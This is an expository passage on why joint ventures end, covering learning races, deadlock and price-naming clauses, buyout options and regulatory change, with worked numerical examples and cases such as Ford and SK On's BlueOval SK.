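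In the model by Arora and colleagues, the faster learner can sometimes gain by learning less. Suppose a joint project is worth 100 and each firm must spend 25 on sharing its knowledge. After sharing, the stronger firm could earn 80 alone and the weaker firm 10. If they split equally what the project adds to these amounts, the weaker firm would get 10 + ½ × (100 − 90) − 25 = −10, so it refuses to share and both firms get nothing. If the stronger firm limits its learning so that it could earn only 50 alone, the weaker firm gets 5 and agrees, and the stronger firm gets 45.

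More generally, sharing is worthwhile for both firms only if the gap between what they could earn alone afterwards is no larger than V − I, where V is the project's value and I is the total cost of sharing. In this example, the limit is 100 − 50 = 50. The gap was 70 before the stronger firm limited its learning and 40 after. Firms that learn at similar speeds can both learn as much as possible without the gap exceeding the limit, so the model predicts races mainly between fairly evenly matched firms.

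Arora and colleagues present several companies as examples of restraint. Toyota separated the consultants who help its suppliers from the department that negotiates prices, so that suppliers could reveal their methods without fearing that Toyota would demand a discount. Cisco's head of alliances recommended internal barriers to keep a partner's confidential information away from staff developing similar technology, but this is weaker evidence because the barriers could also protect Cisco against accusations of copying. Toyota also taught its production methods to General Motors, a competitor, which makes little sense if Toyota was trying to win a learning race.

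Arslan's empirical study, *The interplay of competitive and cooperative behavior and differential benefits in alliances* (2018), found that partners may refrain from taking private benefits when an alliance could produce large common benefits and they expect to share them equally. Private benefits were higher when one partner dominated the operations and the partners' tasks depended heavily on each other. The finding about restraint is consistent with the example in which A stays for 16 a year, but Arslan examined how partners divide the gains, not whether they leave after learning.

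### Japanese ventures in the United States

In the 1980s some American writers accused Japanese companies of using joint ventures as Trojan horses to secretly learn their American partners' skills, then buy them out or close the venture and continue alone. Hamel argued that Japanese firms had an advantage because they had a stronger intent to learn, were less transparent and were more receptive.

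*‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?* (Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow, 1999) tested the accusation by following Japanese joint ventures in the United States over time. *Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter a Culturally Distant Market?* (Hennart, Roehl and Hagen, 2002) gives figures from a 1995 version of the study, which began with the 58 Japanese-American ventures manufacturing there in 1980.

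| Outcome by 1989 | Ventures |
|---|---|
| The Japanese partner bought the whole venture | 13 |
| The American partner bought the whole venture | 7 |
| The partners liquidated the venture | 4 |
| Ownership did not change | 21 |
| None of these | 13 |

Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow counted the 13 Japanese purchases as support for the Trojan horse hypothesis. They counted the 7 American purchases and the 21 unchanged ventures, 28 in all, as evidence against it. Even if the Japanese partners had caused every liquidation so they could start again alone, only 17 cases would support the hypothesis. In the published study, they concluded that the Japanese partners did not behave as the hypothesis predicts.

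The Japanese partners made 13 of the 20 purchases. If each side were equally likely to buy out the other, the Japanese partners would make at least that many about 13% of the time by chance. Japanese investment in the United States was also growing quickly in the 1980s, which could explain the extra purchases without any difference in learning.

The number of unchanged ventures overstates the evidence against the hypothesis, because a Japanese firm could absorb its partner's know-how, use it in a separate factory and keep the venture open. It could also use its stronger position to overcharge the venture for parts. Hennart, Roehl and Hagen think both strategies are unlikely to last, because the American partner could withdraw, block decisions or contribute less. But they accept that the data can't definitively refute the hypothesis.

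The study therefore also tested whether Japanese firms that entered the United States through a joint venture grew faster than those that entered alone, as they should have if they gained an advantage by exploiting American partners. It compared the size of 65 Japanese companies' American operations in 1989, all of which had begun manufacturing there by 1985. After accounting for years in the country, the parent's cash flow, its exports and industry growth, entry through a joint venture had no significant effect on the number of employees, products or subsidiaries.

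The result is evidence against a large advantage, but not against a moderate one. Estimated employment was about 23% lower for firms that had entered through a joint venture, with a margin of error from nearly 60% lower to about 40% higher. Hennart, Roehl and Hagen also note that opposite effects could cancel out, for example if a Japanese firm gained from its partner's help but lost some of its own know-how to the partner.

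Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. Ishii and Hennart (2009), in *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe*, tracked every two-partner Japanese-European venture that was manufacturing in Europe in 1987 until 1996. They compared the Trojan horse view with "cooperative specialisation", in which each partner keeps doing what it does best and relies on the other for the rest. More ventures followed the path predicted by cooperative specialisation than the one predicted by the Trojan horse view. Ishii and Hennart (2010), in *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe*, compared ventures in the two regions and reached the same conclusion.

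Ishii and Hennart note that ventures can dissolve for reasons other than stolen knowledge. If they counted any of those dissolutions as evidence for the Trojan horse view, they overstated its support, yet it still did worse. However, a partner that learned everything it wanted and stayed would count as evidence against the view. The studies show that most of these Japanese firms did not quickly learn and leave, but they can't show how much either side learned.

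### What a venture's age can show

If partners leave once they have learned enough, the hazard rate should rise as ventures get older. Mata and Portugal interpreted the pattern in Portugal this way. Suppose that in each of 100 ventures, the faster learner ends the venture as soon as it finishes learning, and 20 finish in each year from the second to the sixth. The hazard rate would be 20% in the second year, then 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%.

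But the rates would be the same if the 100 ventures were research projects and 20 finished each year, or if each contract let one partner buy the other out and 20 did so each year. A rising hazard rate is therefore compatible with learning races but does little to distinguish them from planned endings. A falling rate doesn't rule out races either, because the quick learners may leave first.

A better test would measure what each partner had learned while the venture was still running. If learning causes the endings, ventures should end sooner when one partner's skills are easy to copy, and the faster learner should usually be the one that leaves or buys out the other. If ventures end because their projects are complete, most should close near the planned finishing date. If they end because a partner uses an option to buy, the purchase should come soon after the contract first allows it, whoever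 learned faster.

Özman and Llerena (2014), in *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, measured learning, though only after the alliances had ended. They studied 128 technology alliances from 1984 to 1987, covering 223 pairs of firms. For each pair, they calculated the share of each firm's patent citations that referred to the other firm's patents, then added the two shares to get an index. If 5% of one firm's citations went to its partner and 3% of the partner's went back, the index would be 0.08. They compared the index for the five years before each alliance with the index for the five years after it.

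Learning between the firms rose with the length of the alliance up to a point, then fell. This fits the idea that partners gradually run out of things to learn. But if they always left at that point, few alliances should have lasted beyond it. Some of the long alliances may have had other purposes, or the partners may have needed more time because their skills were hard to teach. The index adds citations in both directions, so it can't show which partner learned more or whether that partner then left.

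## What happens when partners who share control cannot agree?

Partners who trust each other with their know-how can still disagree about what their venture should do next. A deadlock is a dispute that partners with equal or veto rights cannot settle between themselves. It is the most direct way that sharing control could end a venture, because a business with a single owner does not face it.

### How shared control produces deadlock

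Suppose the owners of the power plant and the coal mine each hold half of the washing company and appoint two directors to its board. A new washing drum would be worth 6 to the plant's owner and cost the mine's owner 2. The directors split two to two, so the company keeps its old drum.

A single owner of the plant, the mine and the washing company would buy the drum because the total gain would be 4. The joint owners could also buy it if the plant's owner paid the mine's owner between 2 and 6, but they might not agree on the amount. The mine's owner could claim that the drum would cost it 5, and the plant's owner might have no way to check.

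Unequal shares don't necessarily prevent deadlock. If the plant's owner held 70% of the company, its directors could win an ordinary vote. But the smaller partner usually asks for a list of decisions that need both partners' consent, such as the annual budget, large loans and the sale of the company. On those decisions, a 30% stake carries as much power as a 50% stake. The list protects the smaller partner against hold-up and appropriation, but it also lets either side block every decision on it.

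The head of a single firm could settle such a dispute by order. In a deadlocked venture, the existing arrangements usually continue, so the damage depends on how soon the business needs a new decision. A warehouse with long leases could run for years on last year's budget, but a chip factory that needs new machines every two years could not.

Partners accept this risk surprisingly often. Hauswald and Hege found that 80% of ventures incorporated in the United States between 1985 and 2000 had two partners. In more than 70% of those, the partners held equal shares, so more than half of all the ventures were split equally between two partners.

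### Does equal control last?

Researchers disagree about whether equal control shortens a venture's life. In a 1983 study of 37 joint ventures, Peter Killing found that ventures run by one parent did better than those managed by both. In 1992, however, Linda Blodgett found that ventures with equal shares were more stable than those with a majority owner.

The two findings are compatible, because Killing looked at who managed the venture and Blodgett looked at who owned it. If the plant and the mine each owned half of the washing company but the plant's engineers ran it, Killing would class it as dominated by one parent and Blodgett as equal. Partners might do best to split the shares equally and let one of them make the daily decisions.

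Chung and Beamish (2010), in *The Trap of Continual Ownership Change in International Equity Joint Ventures*, propose that the effect of shared control depends on whether the partners have already changed their ownership shares. Under the original agreement, shared control makes the venture more stable because each partner needs the other and has reason to overlook small offences. Once they renegotiate, the balance of power breaks down and shared control becomes a source of conflict. Disappointed partners may then keep changing their shares without fixing what went wrong.

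Suppose the washing company loses money and the plant's owner raises its stake from 50% to 60%. The mine's owner can now be outvoted, so it demands a veto over the budget. When they next disagree about the budget, the plant's owner tries to buy another 20% to remove the veto. Each change also disrupts the working routines the two sides' staff had built up.

Chung's earlier dissertation supports part of this account. It covered 5,053 international joint ventures in 46 countries between 1986 and 2003, according to Florida International University, where he then taught. The hazard rate rose and then fell for ventures that kept their original ownership structure, but for those that changed it, the rate kept rising with each further change.

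However, poor performance could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 ventures are troubled and 100 are healthy, and that half of the troubled ones and 10% of the healthy ones end, whether or not the partners change their shares. If partners change the shares in 40 troubled ventures and 10 healthy ones, 21 of those 50 ventures end (42%), compared with 39 of the other 150 (26%). Ownership changes would appear to make ventures more likely to end, but only because partners made them more often in troubled ventures.

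*Performance, Partner Relationship, and Ownership Change in International Joint Ventures* (2015), a study of Korean firms' ventures in Asia, found that ownership was more likely to change when performance was low. A convincing test of the trap would compare ventures that performed equally badly but did and did not change their ownership shares.

### From escalation to liquidation

Contracts often require partners to try several remedies before they can end a venture. The first is usually escalation, in which the venture's directors refer the dispute to senior executives of the parent companies. The executives can make trades that the directors cannot. For example, the plant's chief executive might offer the mine a longer coal contract in return for its vote on the drum. But escalation does little if the directors were already following the executives' instructions.

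Partners often try mediation next. A mediator can help them find a compromise but cannot impose one. An arbitrator can impose a decision, which is useful when the question is whether one partner broke the contract. Partners are less willing to let an outsider make a business judgement, such as whether to buy a new drum.

If talks fail, the contract may let a partner sell its share to the other (a put option) or buy the other's share (a call option). Some partners agree on these options as a planned investment, but here they serve as a way out of a dispute. The contract needs a method for setting the price, such as a formula or an independent valuation. A fixed formula can soon go out of date, and a valuer has to estimate what the business would be worth without the dispute.

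Under a price-naming clause, also called a shotgun clause or a Texas shootout, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The last resort is liquidation, in which the partners sell the assets, pay the debts and divide what remains. Liquidation wastes the most value when the assets are highly specialized. A washing line built for one mine's coal might be worth 100 in use and 20 as scrap, so either owner might accept a poor settlement to avoid liquidation.

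Ankura's *Dealmaker Briefing* (2022) reports how often such terms appear in 81 joint venture agreements from around the world. The median agreement listed seven events that allow a partner to leave. Deadlock was among the most common, along with breach of contract, insolvency and a change in a partner's ownership. Only 15% contained a price-naming clause, and fewer than 5% set a pricing formula in advance.

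About 60% of the agreements also let at least one partner leave without any such event, nearly always with restrictions, such as a duty to offer its share to the other partner first. Because a partner can leave these ventures without a deadlock, it is harder to infer from an exit that the partners had reached one.

### How the price-naming clause works

Suppose A values the whole venture at 120 and B values it at 100. Each owns half, so a half share is worth 60 to A and 50 to B. If A names the price and knows B's value, it can name just over 50. B would rather sell at that price than buy A's half, so A pays just over 50 for a share worth 60 to it. A gains almost 10, while B gains almost nothing.

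If B names the price and knows A's value, it can ask for just under 60. A would lose by selling at that price, so it buys, and B gets the 10. In both cases the venture goes to A, which values it more, but the partner that names the price takes the whole gain.

The clause works badly if B cannot raise the money to buy. A can then name a price of 30. B would like to buy A's half at that price, but instead has to sell its own half, which is worth 50 to B, for 30.

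| Who names the price | Price of a half share | Who buys | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, knowing B's value | 50 | A | 10 | 0 |
| B, knowing A's value | 60 | A | 0 | 10 |
| A, when B has no cash | 30 | A | 30 | −20 |

More time to find a lender would help B, as would the right to pay in instalments from the venture's profits. Practitioners regard 30 to 60 days as a reasonable time to respond. Courts may also examine an offer that exploits a partner's lack of money, but B would have to sue first.

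The clause can also give the venture to the partner that values it less, if the one that names the price misjudges the other. Suppose B still values the venture at 100 and expects A to pay at least 55 for a half share. B names 55, but A values the whole venture at only 104. A half share is worth 52 to A, so it sells. B ends up owning the whole venture, having paid 55 for a half share it values at 50.

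Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, identified this flaw and asked when partners can avoid it. They call a dissolution efficient if the partner that values the business most ends up with all of it. They also require that every partner expects to do at least as well as it would by keeping its share. In their model, each partner knows only its own valuation, valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution, and everyone has enough cash.

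Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) prove that equal partners can always dissolve efficiently with a simple auction. In one version, each partner submits a sealed bid for the whole business. With two partners, the higher bidder gets the business and pays the other partner half the average of the two bids. Suppose A values the business at 120 and B values it at 100, and each knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 140. By the paper's formula, a partner with valuation v should bid 100 + ⅔(v − 100), so A bids 113.3 and B bids 100. A wins and pays B half of 106.7, or 53.3. Relative to what each thought their half of the business was worth, A gains 6.7 and B gains 3.3.

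This works even if neither partner bids honestly. A partner with a high valuation expects to buy, so it bids less than the business is worth to it, while one with a low valuation expects to sell, so it bids more than the business is worth to it. But both follow the same bidding rule, so the partner with the higher valuation still bids more.

This auction treats the partners as equals, so a partner with a much larger share may refuse to take part. If valuations are evenly spread, as in the example, the auction works for two partners as long as neither owns more than 57.7%. A more complicated bidding game, which first compensates the larger owner, works up to about 79%, or more exactly when r<sub>1</sub>² + r<sub>2</sub>² ≤ ⅔, where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the two shares.

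Equal shares therefore make it easier for partners to block each other, but also to separate well. Cramton and colleagues suggest that this could influence how partners initially divide ownership. But their proof shows only that a good procedure exists, and partners still have to agree to use it, preferably before they quarrel.

### Why partners rarely use the clause

Experienced lawyers say they have rarely, if ever, seen a partner trigger a price-naming clause. In a survey by an American association of property investment trusts, all 33 respondents had such clauses, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, explain this by comparing the clause with an ordinary offer to buy or sell, which the other partner can reject.

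Suppose two equal partners own a venture worth 150 while they share it and 250 if either owns it alone. If one partner has to name a price at which the other can choose to buy or sell, the best price it can name is 125, which leaves each partner with 125. It could do better by making an ordinary offer to buy the other half for just over 75. The other partner would gain slightly by accepting, because its half is worth only 75 while they share the venture, and the buyer would end up with almost 175.

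The clause removes the option of staying together, so a partner can no longer use it as a threat to get a low offer accepted. This threat is strongest in a serious deadlock. In the example of A and B, suppose a deadlock reduced the value of B's half from 50 to 30, but the venture would still be worth 100 to B as sole owner. A could then buy B's half for just over 30 with an ordinary offer. Under the clause, A would still have to name a price of about 50, because B would buy A's half at any lower price.

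A low offer can fail, however. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the venture is worth 400 when shared and 500 under one owner, and only the partner that receives the offer knows whether it is. That partner will reject 75 if the value is high, and the venture will stay in joint ownership. The other partner's expected payoff from offering 75 is still 0.75 × 175 + 0.25 × 200 = 181.25, compared with 125 from the clause. A partner can therefore rationally risk prolonging joint ownership in the hope of buying at a lower price.

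A partner that knows less about the venture has another reason to avoid the clause. If a passive investor names a price, the managing partner will buy when the venture is worth more than that and sell when it is worth less. Either way, the investor gets a bad price.

Brooks and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 116 students, who played 16 rounds for money with the values above. Each pair made one offer and one response per round.

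| Who knew the value | Value when shared | Offers that used price-naming | Pairs still in joint ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 150 | 6% | 14% |
| Both partners | 400 | 9% | 16% |
| Only the one receiving the offer | 150 | 16% | 24% |
| Only the one receiving the offer | 400 | 16% | 51% |
| Only the one making the offer | 150 | 38% | 26% |
| Only the one making the offer | 400 | 28% | 39% |

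Most students avoided price-naming in every condition. A price-naming offer always ended joint ownership, so every failure to separate followed an ordinary offer. But when only one partner knew the value, that partner used price-naming in about a third of their offers, although the theory predicted that they never would. The experiment allowed only one offer per round, while real partners can make another, better offer, so it probably overstates how often partners fail to separate.

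The Danish brewer Carlsberg shared Baltic Beverages Holding, a brewing business in Russia and neighbouring countries, with the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Their agreement contained a price-naming clause, but Carlsberg instead joined Heineken in bidding for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. The venture's chairman, who also worked for Scottish & Newcastle, accused Carlsberg of trying to get the venture "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle claimed a breach of their agreement. After months of costly negotiation, it accepted a takeover in 2008, and Carlsberg got full control of the venture without naming a price for it.

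One remedy is to make the clause compulsory, which Brooks and colleagues recommend when the partners have similar abilities and finances. The contract also has to specify who names the price, which such clauses typically leave open. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, found that this omission leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes when one partner knows more than the other. If the contract doesn't specify who names the price, a court can sometimes decide. New York Business Divorce's *Interview with Professors Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier on Shotguns and Deadlocks* (2013) mentions a Delaware case in which the court ordered one of the two owners of a deadlocked company to make a price-naming offer.

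### Ford and SK On

Ford and the South Korean battery maker SK On each owned half of BlueOval SK, which operated two battery plants in Kentucky and one in Tennessee under an $11.4 billion investment plan. In December 2025, the companies agreed to end the venture. SK On announced in May 2026 that the split was complete, according to The Korea Herald's *SK On completes BlueOval SK split with Ford*. Ford took the Kentucky plants and SK On took the Tennessee plant, so neither partner bought the whole venture.

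Equal ownership made a deadlock possible, but the companies' statements give no sign of one. SK On called the agreement mutual and said it would help the company "respond more effectively to evolving market dynamics", Utility Dive reported. Ford at first said only that it was aware of the announcement, according to Batteries International. Companies have little reason to publicise a quarrel, so these statements alone cannot rule one out.

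Other evidence suggests that the market was the main cause. In the same month, Ford dropped its plan to build electric trucks on the Tennessee site, a decision that did not depend on a joint board. WKMS's *Ford changed direction on plans for its West Tennessee plant* (2026) reports that Ford blamed "lower-than-expected demand, high costs and regulatory changes". The battery plant there was complete but had not started production. The Korea Herald's *From SK On to CATL* also attributes the end of the venture to weak demand for electric cars.

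Other carmakers left battery ventures around the same time. General Motors sold its interest in a Michigan plant to LG Energy Solution and, in August 2026, its 49.99% stake in an Indiana venture to Samsung SDI, according to *美国车企，败走电池* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Stellantis sold its stake in a Canadian plant. Several pairs of partners are unlikely to have deadlocked by coincidence just as demand fell short of their plans.

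Shared control may still have influenced how the Ford venture ended. Ford now plans to make batteries for energy storage in Kentucky with technology from CATL, a Chinese competitor of SK On. SK On would have had little reason to approve that plan for a plant it half owned. SK On wants to sell batteries from Tennessee to other customers, and it expects the split to reduce its debt by about 5.4 trillion won ($3.6 billion). Weak demand gave both companies a reason to change their plans, and separate ownership let each do so without the other's consent.

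Both carmakers kept some ties with their partners. SK On will supply Ford from the Tennessee plant under a contract. General Motors and Samsung SDI signed an agreement to develop a new generation of batteries together, so they replaced their joint venture with another hybrid arrangement.

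## When is a buyout or closure planned, or caused from outside?

Some partners plan from the start that one will buy the venture, or that both will close it if a test fails. Other ventures end because a parent changes its strategy or a government changes its rules. These endings raise the termination rate even when the partners work well together.

### A right to expand later

Kogut's 1991 article, *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, treats a joint venture as a real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to make a business investment later. The partners invest a little while demand or technology is uncertain. If the market grows, one of them expands the business and buys out the other. Kogut tested this idea on 92 American ventures and found more acquisitions after unexpected growth.

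Suppose firms A and B want to try out a new product (the numbers are invented). They split the 40 cost of a pilot equally, and the pilot needs a skill that B has and A can learn in a year. Demand is then equally likely to turn out high or low. If demand is high, A buys B out for 45, invests 60 more and owns a business worth 180. If demand is low, they scrap the pilot, recover 20 and split the money.

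| Demand | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 − 20 − 45 − 60 = 55 | 45 − 20 = 25 | 80 |
| Low | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20 |
| Expected | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

Every such venture ends within a year, half in integration and half in dissolution. A survival study would record a hazard rate of 100%, yet each venture was worth entering for both firms.

The gain comes from waiting. If the firms had built the whole business at once, they would have spent 100. Assuming the extra 60 of spending adds no value when demand is low, they would gain 80 in the good case and lose 80 in the bad one, for an expected gain of zero. The pilot saves them 60 half the time, which is worth 30 on average.

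A single owner can also run a pilot, so the value of waiting is not in itself a reason to share ownership. Chi and McGuire (1996), in *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning*, point out that an option favours a joint venture only if a firm acting alone would not have it. In the example, A needs B because it doesn't yet have B's skill. Working with a partner can also show a firm how capable the partner is, how hard it works and whether it misuses what it learns, which the firm could hardly find out alone.

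### When a buyout right helps both partners

A right to buy at a fixed price is obviously useful to the partner that holds it, but the other partner may pay for it. Chi and McGuire built a model to find out when both gain. In a simple version, a venture costs I to set up and A owns a share s. A may later buy B's share, or sell its own, at the original cost. When the venture turns out to be worth x, A chooses the largest of three amounts:

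- x − (1 − s)I if it buys
- sx if it stays
- sI if it sells

Suppose A and B each put 50 into a venture, and A has the right to buy B's half or sell B its own half for 50. The venture is later worth 140 or 60, with equal odds. At 140, A gets 90 by buying, 70 by staying and 50 by selling, so it buys. At 60, the same choices give it 10, 30 and 50, so it sells. A therefore expects 70, compared with 50 without these rights. B expects only 30, because it has to either sell a half worth 70 for 50 or buy a half worth 30 for 50. The rights shift an expected 20 from B to A, so B should agree to them only if A compensates it at the start.

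Chi and McGuire show that this always happens if the partners are sure to agree on what the venture is worth. Negotiating the price later doesn't help, because one side still gains what the other loses.

The result changes if the partners may value the venture differently. Suppose the whole venture is worth either 140 or 60 to each partner, independently and with equal odds. Half the time their valuations will differ, and the partner with the higher valuation can then buy the other's half for 50. The purchase adds 40 in value, because the whole venture is worth 140 to the buyer, while the separate halves were worth 70 to the buyer and 30 to the seller. The partners share this gain equally, and the purchase happens half the time, so each partner's expected gain is 10. In the model, a buyout right has positive value for both partners exactly when they expect that their valuations may diverge.

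*Option to acquire or divest a joint venture* (Chi, 2000) compares prices fixed in the first contract with prices negotiated later. The structure of the option affects its value and each partner's payoff, and can influence how the partners set up the venture. In the 1996 model, for example, a firm that holds only the right to buy at a fixed price does best with a small initial share, because it loses less if the venture fails and can still buy the rest if it succeeds.

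Mata and Portugal found that few buyers started with small shares, whereas one might expect many to do so if most buyouts came from such rights. But the small firms in their sample probably had few contracts with these rights, so the finding is weak evidence about ventures whose partners do include them.

The same reasoning applies to the pilot. Suppose demand is high and the partners could either expand the business together or let A buy B out for 45. The table shows how much each partner would gain from the buyout compared with expanding together.

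| What the expanded business is worth | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 to both partners | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| 180 to A, 100 to B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 180 under A alone, but 140 when shared because of disputes | 35 | 5 | 40 |

In the first row, the buyout only moves value from B to A. In the second, it creates value because the business fits A's other products better, a reason unrelated to any trouble in sharing. In the third, it creates the same value by ending the disputes. In all three cases, a researcher would see the same buyout after the same rise in demand. The option account therefore explains why partners might plan a buyout, but it can't rule out that they planned it because they expected sharing to become costly.

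Williamson expected uncertainty to make hybrids less attractive, while the option account implies that it will lead firms to form more of them. Chi and Seth (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of the Choice of Mode for Exploiting Complementary Capabilities*, found by simulation that uncertainty can have either effect, depending on other conditions. Where it encourages joint ventures, an uncertain industry could have both many new ventures and many early endings.

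### ABB and Westinghouse

In the power-generation venture between ABB and Westinghouse, ABB had a right to buy and Westinghouse had a right to sell. If both rights had the same price and date, ABB would buy when the venture was worth more than the price, and Westinghouse would sell when it was worth less. ABB would end up as the owner either way, so the contract would amount to a delayed sale.

Kogut, writing in Chief Executive, offers two reasons why Westinghouse might have accepted. It may have been unable to commit to leaving the business at once, or it may have been helping ABB until ABB could run the American operations alone. He wrote while the venture was still running, so his account is evidence of what the partners planned but cannot show how the venture ended.

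Kogut also suggests judging such ventures differently, by whether the parent earned more than it would have by selling immediately. He applies the idea to Honeywell in computers, Firestone in tyres and Dresser in trucks. Answering the Trojan horse accusation, he asks whether these companies were simply no longer willing to continue alone. If so, a Japanese buyout could have been what the American partner wanted.

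The National Law Review's *An Alternative to Mergers and Acquisitions (M&A)* recommends a joint venture as the first step of a staged sale when the buyer can't raise the money or the economy is too uncertain. The seller starts to exit, and the buyer learns more about the business than buyers usually can before paying for all of it.

A staged sale can also help when know-how is hard to price and the buyer can't easily monitor how well the seller teaches it. Chi and McGuire suggest giving the seller a large initial share, so that its income comes mainly from the venture's profits until the buyer takes over. The seller then has a reason to teach well, and the buyer can refuse to complete the purchase if the training is poor. But the buyer may leave with what it has learned without paying for it, so the arrangement works best when the assets are mostly physical. If it works, the outcome resembles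 the end of a learning race, except that the teaching partner is paid.

Ankura's *Running for the Exits* advises partners to consider an unconditional right to buy or sell if one of them plans to acquire the venture later, sell its business in stages or use the venture temporarily to learn. Yandex, a Russian internet company, is a more recent case than ABB. According to Ankura's *At Will Exit in JV Agreements*, Yandex announced that it was buying Uber's stakes in their joint food, delivery and self-driving ventures and had obtained a $2 billion option on Uber's stake in their ride-hailing venture.

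These cases may be unusual, since Chi and Seth state that the vast majority of ventures have no explicit option clause. In Ankura's other survey, 60% of agreements let a partner leave at will, but that right need not include an option to buy or sell at a set price, so the figure is consistent with Chi and Seth's claim. Ankura adds that partners negotiate most exits rather than following the contract mechanically.

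Partners can still plan a buyout without writing it down, and a clause can matter even if nobody invokes it. For instance, if one partner has the right to buy at 45, the other can't hold out for 60. Contracts therefore don't show every planned ending, but option clauses are so rare that most buyouts probably don't follow a written plan.

### When a parent changes its strategy

A parent may end a profitable venture because it wants to leave the industry or needs cash for something else. Suppose a chemicals company decides to concentrate on paint. It sells its half of a fertiliser venture, along with two fertiliser plants it owns outright. The sale of the plants is good evidence that shared ownership was not the reason. If the company had kept the plants, sharing would be a more likely cause, though the company might also have sold the venture first because its partner was a ready buyer.

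*The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture* (Kumar, 2005) groups the endings of joint ventures by the parent's reason. When parents sold ventures to narrow their range of products, the sales created significant value. Purchases made to expand did not show the same gain. The first result fits the chemicals example, since a parent can benefit from ending a venture even if nothing was wrong with the venture.

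A parent company's managers may use spare cash to buy out a partner and enlarge their company, even if the purchase is a bad use of shareholders' money. Reuer and Miller (1996) tested this idea on international ventures that one parent bought in full. The buyer's share price reacted better when insiders, such as managers, owned more of its shares, and when the buyer combined debt with plentiful free cash flow (the money left after a firm has paid for its worthwhile investments). Managers who own shares bear part of the cost of a bad purchase, and debt payments leave them less money to waste. If managers' wish to enlarge their company drives some buyouts, a joint venture may end even though it was working better than the full ownership that replaces it.

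### When governments stop requiring a local partner

When a government stops requiring foreign companies to have a local partner, those companies may buy out partners they never wanted, and new investors may enter without one. Desai, Foley and Hines (2004), in *The Costs of Shared Ownership*, found that American multinationals' use of joint ventures for their foreign affiliates had declined markedly over the previous 20 years.

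Whole ownership was most common when a company coordinated production across several countries, transferred technology to its affiliates or benefited from worldwide tax planning. But this pattern alone can't show whether these conditions led to whole ownership or resulted from it. A company might take full ownership because it wants to ship parts between its factories, or start shipping parts because it already owns all the factories.

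To separate the two, Desai and colleagues studied how companies responded to legal changes they had not chosen. Some host countries relaxed their ownership rules, and the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 imposed tax penalties on joint ventures. Companies then replaced joint ventures with wholly owned affiliates and expanded their internal trade and technology transfers. The researchers infer that whole ownership and internal trade make each other more valuable. They estimate that the growing importance of transactions within the firm explains as much as one-fifth to three-fifths of the decline in joint ventures.

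Trade between a joint venture and one of its owners can cause conflict with the other owner. Suppose an American company and a local partner each own half of a factory that sells parts to the American company. The factory pays 40% tax and the American company pays 20%. Cutting the price of the parts by 10 reduces the factory's profit after tax by 6 and raises the American company's by 8, so together the owners gain 2. But the local partner loses 3, half of the factory's loss, while the American company gains 5. The partner will therefore object unless it gets compensation, and the two may have to bargain again whenever the price changes, whereas a sole owner could change the price without bargaining.

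International production grew for reasons outside these ventures, but its growth made shared ownership more costly. That part of the decline lends some support to the causal claim, because a feature of shared ownership helped push companies out of it. Ventures that existed only because the law required them are different. Their end shows that the foreign partner would have preferred to own the business alone, but it is weak evidence about partners who chose each other freely.

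Many firms choose to share ownership even when the law doesn't require it. *Whole vs shared ownership of foreign affiliates* (2009) examined 1,512 Japanese investments in manufacturing affiliates in 22 OECD countries that did not require local ownership at the time. Of these affiliates, 45% had shared ownership. The main partner was a local firm in nearly half of the shared affiliates and another Japanese company in 27%. Legal requirements therefore can't explain why most of these ventures existed, and lifting the requirements elsewhere would not remove the other reasons for sharing.

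The American decline is also in how many affiliates have partners, which doesn't measure how long each partnership lasts. Companies may have replaced some joint ventures with licences or other contracts.

### What termination did to the parents' share prices

If most terminations were failures, the parents' share prices should usually fall when investors hear of one. Event studies test this by taking shareholders' actual return and subtracting the return that the market's movement would predict. If a parent's shares rise by 1.5% on the announcement day and the market's movement predicted 0.5%, researchers attribute the remaining 1% to the announcement.

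Jeffrey Reuer's dissertation, *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance*, covered several hundred domestic and international ventures and distinguished nine types of instability by how ownership changed. He found that these changes had mixed effects on the parents' value and concluded that keeping a venture alive could carry a significant opportunity cost. *Shareholder Wealth Effects on Joint Venture Termination* (Reuer, 1997) compared five types of termination by American firms. On average, termination did not change the parents' value, and no type generally did better than the others.

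An average near zero is hard to reconcile with the view that termination normally means failure, but individual terminations could still have done harm. The average would also be zero if half of them raised a parent's value by 2% and half lowered it by 2%. Kumar's results, and Reuer and Miller's results on managers' incentives, suggest that the parent's reason for ending the venture accounts for some of this variation.

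Event studies also tend to miss the value of a planned buyout. In the pilot example, investors who understood the plan should add 22.5 to A's value when the venture starts. When demand proves high, A's gain rises to 55, so they should add another 32.5. By the time A announces the buyout, they already expect it, so the share price should not move. A study of the announcement would find no effect, although the venture was worth 55 to A. Reuer (2000) addressed part of this problem in *Parent Firms across International Joint Venture Life-Cycle Stages* by studying reactions both when ventures formed and when they ended.

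### How much of the drift could this explain?

Ankura's ten-year median life for joint ventures implies that about 6.7% of them end each year. If some ventures were always going to end within ten years, because the partners planned it or because only a temporary rule had brought them together, the rest could end at a lower yearly rate and the median would still be ten years.

| Ventures certain to end within ten years | Yearly rate among the rest that gives a median life of ten years |
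|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 6.7% |
| 10 of 100 | 5.7% |
| 20 of 100 | 4.6% |
| 30 of 100 | 3.3% |

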